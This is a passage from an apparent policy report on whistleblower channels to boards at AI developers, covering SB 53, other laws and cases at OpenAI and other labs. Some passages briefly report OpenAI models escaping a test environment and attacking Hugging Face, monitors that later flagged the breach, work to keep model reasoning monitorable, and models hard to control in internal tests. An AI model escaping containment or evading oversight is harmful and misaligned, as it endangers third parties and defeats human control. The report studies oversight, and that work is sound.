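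The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. To update an anonymous reporter, it needs a two-way system, such as one that gives her a case number and password to read messages and answer questions. If a model's launch is two weeks away, her first update may arrive after it. The law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, and the company can launch the model before it ends.

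An employee who reports a concern anonymously may still be identified. SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify a reporter, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that they will often be able to, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, because there are then fewer possible reporters. A company could protect its covered employees better by opening the channel to all staff, which SB 53 allows but does not require.

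### Full reports or summaries

At least once a quarter, the developer must share the channel's "disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), directors must receive "summaries of disclosures and responses". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the same duty without mentioning summaries. If Greenberg Traurig is right, a company could lawfully give directors only a summary of the researcher's report, as the vice-president did on his slide.

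The wording of SB 53 favours giving directors full reports rather than summaries. The act requires developers to publish "summaries" of their risk assessments and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary" of any assessment of risk from internal use. The clause about directors does not use the word, and neither does the codified version in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). Courts often presume that legislators who use a word in one part of an act and omit it from another intended the difference. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A duty to inform directors would achieve little if the people whose decision is in dispute could write the only account that directors read.

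A company could argue that sharing a report doesn't require handing over a complete copy, and that the reporter's exact words might reveal who she is. The legislative history doesn't settle the matter. The outline of the bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) covers the anonymous process and the monthly updates but omits the quarterly sharing. Protecting the reporter's identity justifies removing a few details, but not replacing four pages with one line. A company that sends its directors only summaries is probably breaking the law, though a court might disagree.

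Even if directors must receive full reports, managers keep considerable control over how and when they receive them. Managers write the responses that accompany each report. They may also add a covering note that makes the concern sound minor, or place the report deep in a long set of board papers. They can wait up to three months before passing a report on. SB 53 therefore creates only a limited board-level channel, although managers cannot lawfully keep a concern from the directors.

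It is also not entirely clear which directors must see the reports, since SB 53 refers to "officers and directors" without saying "all". However, if an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share does not apply "with respect to that officer or director". This exception makes most sense if the company otherwise owes the duty to each officer and director individually, in which case showing the reports to only one director would not be enough.

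An accused chief executive can't use the exception to keep a report from the rest of the board, because the company must still share it with everyone else. But the exception has two weaknesses. The company may still choose to show the report to the accused person, because the exception only removes the duty to do so. The exception also applies only to allegations of wrongdoing. The researcher thinks an executive relied on a weak test, which may be an honest mistake, so he would receive her report along with the others. She could invoke the exception by accusing him of misconduct, but that would be a more serious allegation than she believes is true.

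### Retaliation and remedies

An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation existed. The Institute for Law & AI points out this gap. A sincere employee with thin evidence could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law if the company punished her. The researcher's record of re-examining the test helps, but she would still have to show why a weak test gave her reasonable cause to believe there was a danger.

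A researcher's protection also depends on whom she tells. SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not mention directors, and an independent director is not an employee, so a researcher who emailed one would have to argue that he had authority over her. The whole board can reasonably be said to have that authority because it can dismiss the chief executive, but a single director usually cannot give orders to staff. She would be safer if she also sent the report to her manager or through the official channel. SB 53 does not explicitly protect reports to journalists or the public, even in an emergency.

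If the company dismisses her, she can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Placing this burden on the company helps her a great deal, because managers rarely put a retaliatory motive in writing. She can also ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable legal fees.

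The penalties are much less likely to deter a company that does not punish employees for reporting concerns but never shows their reports to directors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer makes a misleading statement or fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. This penalty does not cover failing to run the channel or share reports with directors. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum state fine for breaking the whistleblower rules at $10,000, a tiny amount for a company with revenue above $500 million. An employee could sue, but she might never learn that the directors had not seen her report.

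A developer could make its commitment more credible by stating in its published framework that it will share the reports quarterly. If it then stopped, it would violate the framework and could face the larger penalty.

### Gaps in SB 53's coverage

The most important omission from SB 53's whistleblower protections is contractors. Developers often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations, the work that gave the researcher her evidence. The Assembly committee listed the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition to the bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. If the researcher worked for an outside testing firm, she would have no right to use the developer's channel and no protection under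 SB 53. A contractor who had worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that she was really an employee.

Employees outside the covered group still have some protection under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It covers any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency, a person with authority over them or a colleague who can investigate. Because SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework, the product manager would be protected if he reported such a violation. He would not have the same protection if he reported a danger that involved no violation.

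Even covered employees cannot use SB 53's danger provision for every serious danger. A risk of 40 deaths is too small, and hundreds of deaths may not count if they would occur in separate incidents. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition also excludes a cyberattack of any scale if a person directs a model to carry it out. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government as well. Tech Policy Press objects to this exclusion, arguing that lawful government uses of AI could still have catastrophic consequences.

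An employee who distrusts the company's channel can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline instead. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the outside routes for having no confidentiality requirements, but according to the Assembly committee's account of existing law, officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. From 2027, the attorney general will send the legislature anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This information will not show how many concerns employees raised inside their companies or how many of those reached directors.

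### Other states and Congress

New York protects more people through an ordinary employment law. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a supervisor or public body a practice they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Significant harm to even one person can qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If the researcher worked in New York, she would not lose protection by being a contractor or have to show that more than 50 people were at risk. But Section 740 does not require companies to send her concern to their directors.

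New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will mainly require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. Neither duty would require developers to pass an employee's warning to the board. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, has also opened a confidential portal and encouraged workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies.

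Congress could change what these states require. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315), according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's wording may be narrower than that description. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a clause that would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include a channel for employees, so California's requirement for one might survive.

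On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help the researcher more directly. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The protection would cover reports of security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The researcher could argue that her managers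 failed to do so when they ignored her warning. But the bill would not create a route to directors.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A broader House package, H.R. 8516, also includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

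*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that Congress should expand the current proposals. It cites the *Right to Warn* signatories' complaint about laws that cover only illegal activity.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not enforceable, and a board committee would not by itself give employees a way to reach it.

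### European Union

The EU's whistleblowing directive, Directive 2019/1937, requires all companies with 50 or more workers, not just AI developers, to have an internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Google described similar deadlines to the Future of Life Institute. The directive also protects contractors, former workers and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. People may report directly to a public authority instead.

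Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied these protections to people who report infringements of the act. A report must still concern a breach of EU law, but in Europe the researcher's technical criticism could qualify. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, and a short test with poor tools might not meet that standard. California, by contrast, mostly requires a developer to follow the framework it wrote for itself. However, a researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't use the directive against her American employer, because it works through the national laws of EU member states.

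The directive does not require anyone to tell the board about a report. Its recitals, which explain the law but do not bind companies, mention a board member only as one of several people who might handle reports at a smaller company.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. In Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples of such a culture include staff who feel comfortable raising concerns, internal channels that people use, and annual reminders about the whistleblower policy. Another is that the company does not retaliate against people who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, even if nobody broke a law.

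Measure 8.3 does not require signatories to give employees a way to raise concerns with directors. Measure 8.1 comes closer, since it asks signatories to assign oversight of systemic risk and suggests a board committee for that role. A developer could follow both measures even if its compliance department handled every employee concern and the committee heard only from management.

### What a stock market listing would add

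OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give employees a route to independent directors if their shares traded on an American exchange, but only for concerns about accounting and auditing. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and to let employees submit such concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee must consist of independent directors, though newly listed companies have up to a year to comply fully. Congress passed the act after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, where senior executives had taken part in the fraud and were unlikely to screen complaints about it fairly.

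The committee can let a vendor or company staff sort the complaints, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, chose not to prescribe particular procedures. But the directors make that choice, and they can require that any complaint about a senior executive come to them unopened. SB 53, by contrast, leaves the design of the channel to the company.

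The researcher's doubts about a biology test do not concern accounting or auditing, so Section 301 does not require the company to include them in its complaint system. The company could still let the audit committee accept safety concerns, at little extra expense if it already had to build the system. But a committee chosen for its financial expertise might not know how to assess her report. Delaware's duty of oversight may give directors another reason to ask for such reports, but it does not give employees a right to send them.

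Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley could be more useful to her. It protects employees of listed companies from retaliation when they report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, a violation of SEC rules or certain other frauds. They can report to a supervisor, to someone at the company with authority to investigate, or to the government. Suppose a listed developer told investors that it rigorously tests every model for biological risks. If the researcher reasonably believed that this was false and would matter to investors, she could report the weak test as possible securities fraud. This route would not help an employee whose company had told investors nothing specific about the test.

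An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the department does not reach a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to federal court. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that she does not have to prove that the company intended to retaliate. She must still show that her report contributed to the company's action against her.

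The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers whistleblowers more money than Sarbanes-Oxley, but only if they report to the SEC. An employee can sue for retaliation directly in federal court and seek double back pay, and someone whose information leads to SEC penalties above $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), Paul Somers, a vice-president at a real estate company, claimed that it had dismissed him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. He had missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not told the SEC before he lost his job.

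An employee who reports a suspected fraud only to the audit committee has used the route that Congress told the committee to create, but she can rely only on the weaker Sarbanes-Oxley remedies. A careful lawyer would probably advise her to write to the SEC at the same time, even if she would rather let the directors deal with the problem first.

### Which rules reach the board

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it take a concern to the board? | Does it protect a safety concern that breaks no law? |
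|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Yes, at least quarterly, for reports through a large developer's internal channel | Yes, for covered employees who report a catastrophic risk |
| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | In force | No | No |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | In force | No | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not among its main duties | Not among its main duties |
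| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill, not passed | No | Yes, if the company failed to respond to a specific danger |
| White House accord | Voluntary | It provides for a board committee but does not bind companies | No enforceable protection |
| EU whistleblowing directive and AI Act | In force | No | No, though inadequate testing may itself be a breach |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 8.3 | Voluntary | No | Partly, through a promise that covers reports to authorities |
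| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 301 | In force for listed companies | Yes, through the audit committee's procedures, for accounting and auditing only | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | In force for listed companies | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | In force | No | No, and it protects only people who report to the SEC |

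## Cases at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Few of the employees in the known cases had a formal route to a director. One stopped a director in a hallway, others sent private emails, and several wrote to executives, but their concerns apparently went no further. Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, because its former staff have spoken freely and a lawsuit exposed much of its internal history. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about other developers.

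### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

In late 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the required approval from a joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI staff. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned the test at the meeting. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan raised the test with Altman in a 2024 letter.

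That employee raised a safety concern directly with a director, but only because the two happened to meet, and the test had already begun by then.

In autumn 2023, two senior executives gave the directors more serious reasons to doubt what Altman told them. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and himself a director, who believed that Altman lied to colleagues and set them against one another. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, at their request. He used disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The deposition was for *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused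 the company of abandoning its charitable mission.

Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, so she knew a good deal about the complaint while the chief executive knew nothing about it. According to Hagey, Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint safety board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who contradicted Altman.

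On November 17, the independent directors and Sutskever removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave employees no examples. According to Hagey, they felt unable to reveal how much of the evidence came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever left the company in May 2024 and Murati that September.

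Directors who protect the identity of an employee who reports a concern may be unable to defend how they act on the report. OpenAI's directors kept Murati's role as a source secret and could say almost nothing to employees who wanted to know why the chief executive was gone.

Sutskever also admitted under oath that he had relied on Murati's accounts without checking them with the people involved, and that the board had rushed because it lacked experience. The directors had an unfiltered report that nobody had verified. An investigator could have interviewed the people in the screenshots and heard Altman's side before the vote, but that would have given Altman time to organise against the directors, which is presumably why they didn't try it.

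### The outside review and the hotline

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's removal. OpenAI announced the results on March 8, 2024, and said the lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The lawyers found that trust between the previous board and Altman had broken down, and that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. They also found that his conduct did not require his removal and that concerns about product safety or security had not led to the decision.

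That last finding seems to conflict with Toner's account. In a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had. Both could be true if the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman rather than because they thought a particular product was dangerous. But directors who meet a few times a year depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them about safety, so distrust of the chief executive is hard to separate from concern about safety. Outsiders cannot check how the lawyers separated the two, because OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

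OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors at the same time. The hotline addressed a different problem from the one in November, since Sutskever and Murati had no trouble reaching directors. It would have been more useful to the employee in the hallway if a director read the reports, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would. Three months later *Right to Warn*, most of whose signatories were from OpenAI, still called for an anonymous process, so the hotline had evidently not satisfied them.

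### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI punished him specifically for going to board members. He worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Nearly all the details come from his own account, which he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024.

In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its models or its most important research secrets. He showed the memo to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After what he called a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of directors. The directors pressed executives about security, he said, and within days the executives made it clear they were unhappy with him. The personnel department then gave him a formal warning for sharing the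 memo with the board.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Some months earlier, he had removed what he considered sensitive from a document about preparing for advanced AI and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him that he would have received only a warning if he had not already received one over the memo.

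OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security, including an incident that she said the company had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. He said the incident happened after his memo, so they may have been describing different events.

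If his account is right, the directors did what a board should do with such a memo, and the employee suffered as a result. Some leaders had already read the memo, so management can't have objected because its content was new. The formal warning, which neither side has published, would be the best evidence because it would show whether the personnel department treated a message to directors as an offence. The leak allegation doesn't settle the matter, since a company can have a genuine complaint about confidentiality and still punish the employee more harshly because he has annoyed his superiors.

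It isn't known whether the directors who received the memo learned of the warning, or whether anyone consulted them before the dismissal.

### The agreements that departing staff signed

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and had told them that if they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the *Right to Warn* letter, refused to sign the agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

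Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity, that he was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken any equity back. *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because he may have signed without reading every clause. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise within a week of the first report.

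Altman had rejoined the board in March, so at least one director had signed the relevant papers, but no evidence has emerged that the independent directors knew about the threat. OpenAI had announced its hotline only two months earlier. Publicity led the company to change its practice. The person who took the largest known risk to make the matter public had already resigned.

That summer, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's earlier non-disclosure agreements, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Senator Grassley (2024), who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures to regulators. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, five senators asked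 about OpenAI's channels for employee concerns and to whom those channels reported.

### Warnings that apparently stopped with executives

The senators wrote partly because OpenAI employees had warned that the company rushed the safety tests of its latest model, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Their complaint was much like that of the researcher in the pathogen example. The warning reached *The Washington Post* and the Senate, but it is unclear whether it reached OpenAI's directors before the launch.

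A 2026 case is better documented. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* describes the exchange, based on messages that *The New York Times* viewed. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols. Months later, in July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

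OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. But the employees had reached the people in charge without a hotline and failed to persuade them. A director who had the emails could have asked people with less stake in the launch date what the company would lose by delaying the tests until someone was watching them. There is no public evidence that a director saw the emails before the attack.

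Better monitoring might well have helped. On October 29, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). This is weaker evidence than a live test, because OpenAI could have designed the monitors with the Hugging Face attack in mind. But it suggests that the two employees had identified a problem the company could have fixed.

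Some of these disputes involve risks short of catastrophe. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) attributed the dismissal to her warning. The *Journal* also reported OpenAI's explanation that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation false. The public record does not show that she took her objections to directors.

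### The dismissals of October 2026

Unlike the two employees who emailed executives, Mikita Balesni talked to a director. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety employees, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around October 1, 2026.

Their main concern was that new model designs would make AI systems harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of trouble. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni said he had circulated the draft at work and discussed it with one director and one senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction in Hindustan Times. Korbak and colleagues went further in their letter, writing that Balesni had coordinated his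 work on cross-company commitments with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it.

Nobody has named the board member, and it is unclear what that person did with the proposal. Management knew about it anyway, since Balesni had posted a link to a similar outside proposal in an internal channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed him simply for going behind management's back, though executives may have disliked his campaign.

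The outside proposal came from Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his own version with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets before sending it. Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt, who was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation and had argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

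On September 1, *The Information* published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three, among others, to come to meetings and unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to *The Information*, and the three deny being the source.

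They also gave separate accounts of what OpenAI told them.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and kept his managers informed | Signal was not an approved app, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals |
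| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem |

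OpenAI answered their letter on October 9, in a note from its research leaders that Financial Express published in full. The leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them. They praised the three for challenging ideas and agreed that the industry needed a commitment to keep models monitorable. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

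OpenAI has a reasonable case. The design of its models is one of its most valuable secrets, and its staff would have had to keep that secret even from friendly outsiders. Anthropic similarly agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. Disappearing messages also prevent an employer from checking what an employee sent. OpenAI has plausible reasons to say little, since employers often keep personnel matters private and a fuller explanation could expose the information it wants to protect.

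The researchers also have a reasonable case. They said OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled, which makes the charge impossible to answer. Two of them had jobs that required close contact with outsiders, and they wrote that the company was still working out its rules at the time. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Sutskever's choice of disappearing email in 2023 suggests that senior people at OpenAI had the same habit. The practice may have destroyed messages that could have cleared the three researchers.

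Their letter also mentioned rumours inside the company about "a shared board-level memo". They wrote that nobody had raised this with them and that they thought it rested on a mistaken assumption. The memo may not exist. If it does, it could be a confidential paper for directors that somebody passed to outsiders, which would have given OpenAI an ordinary reason to investigate. It could also be a memo that employees wrote together and sent to directors, and the dismissals would then look much more like punishment for using a board-level channel.

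An outsider would need the investigators' findings and any surviving messages to judge which account is closer to the truth. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules but had not campaigned on safety. If the company only warned them, its explanation would be much weaker. None of this is public. Both sides may be sincere, since the researchers may have understood the rules differently from the people who enforced them.

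Outside commentators mostly sided with the researchers. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), the founder of AIWI, argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Koch relied on the same public statements as everyone else. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator thezvi was also suspicious but allowed that the breach might have left OpenAI no choice. He suggested that OpenAI might have stayed silent because the explicit reasons it gave in Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 had made it look worse.

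Whatever the true reason, the dismissals may discourage other staff. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

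### What directors, Congress and the courts did next

The letter went to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, but the public reply came from research leaders, who are part of management. Directors may have looked into the case privately, but any response the committee has published has attracted much less attention than management's. To reassure staff, a committee could announce that it had examined the investigation file, without disclosing its contents.

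On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by November 13. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated August 31, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Democrats were in the minority in the House, so they could not compel answers.

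The researchers do not appear to have sued. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce its investigation file, much as *Musk v. OpenAI* led to Sutskever's testimony about the events of 2023. But it would be slow, since that testimony came almost two years after the events.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have fewer known cases, and none clearly shows an employee taking a safety concern to independent directors. The Future of Life Institute, reviewing the record to November 2025, knew of no new public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at Anthropic since its previous review that summer. It noted that in July 2024, after the dispute at OpenAI, Anthropic had publicly given up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements.

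When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024, it disclosed a few failures to follow the policy, including finishing one set of evaluations three days late. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and it did not say that it had learned of them from an employee's report. The disclosure shows that Anthropic will admit small procedural breaches, but it does not show how the company's noncompliance channel would handle an accusation that an executive had approved a dangerous release.

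According to the Future of Life Institute, Google has a record of conflicts with employees who raised ethical or scientific objections, and has often presented the resulting dismissals as security or academic disputes. The institute's most recent Google case is only loosely relevant, because it didn't concern AI and was the kind of complaint that personnel systems exist to handle. William Huesman, a former director at Google Cloud, claimed in a November 2025 lawsuit that his supervisor had blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct, which included frequent intoxication at work.

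Meta's structure may limit what employees can achieve by taking safety concerns to the board. Demand Progress cited a Reuters report that, according to employees, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the company's chatbots. The report drew on documents in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, and Meta accused the state of choosing them selectively. Zuckerberg also chairs Meta's board and controls most of the shareholder votes. An employee who disagreed with him could approach an independent director, but that director could not outvote him.

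xAI's best-known case went straight to the press. In July 2025, insiders leaked documents to *Business Insider* about Project Skippy, in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok model. Staff were uneasy about consent forms that gave xAI permanent rights to the data. The Future of Life Institute found no public response from xAI by late 2025.

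### Staff disputes in autumn 2026

The arguments inside AI companies broadened considerably after the Hugging Face attack. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying. Workers at several companies then urged top executives to pause development. Others formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments.

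None of these efforts depended on a board. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. It made sense for the signatories to go to the government, because a company's directors can slow their own company but not its competitors. The widespread use of petitions and group chats may also mean that staff expected little from their directors.

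By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed that their companies could not safely release some of their models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

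The companies denied ignoring the problem. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and pointed to a recent delay in training that gave it more time for security work. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI had released two new models a week earlier.

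These employees wanted directors or executives to reconsider the company's direction, whereas the researcher in the pathogen example wants someone to look at one test. A board is the right body to consider the company's direction, because it can overrule a chief executive on strategy. A hotline that opens a case, assigns an investigator and closes the case would handle such a concern badly. Mills does not report whether either board heard the employees' views directly. Anthropic had listed its shares by then, but a listed company's duty to take accounting complaints does not cover fears about an unreleased model.

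### Concerns that leave no public trace

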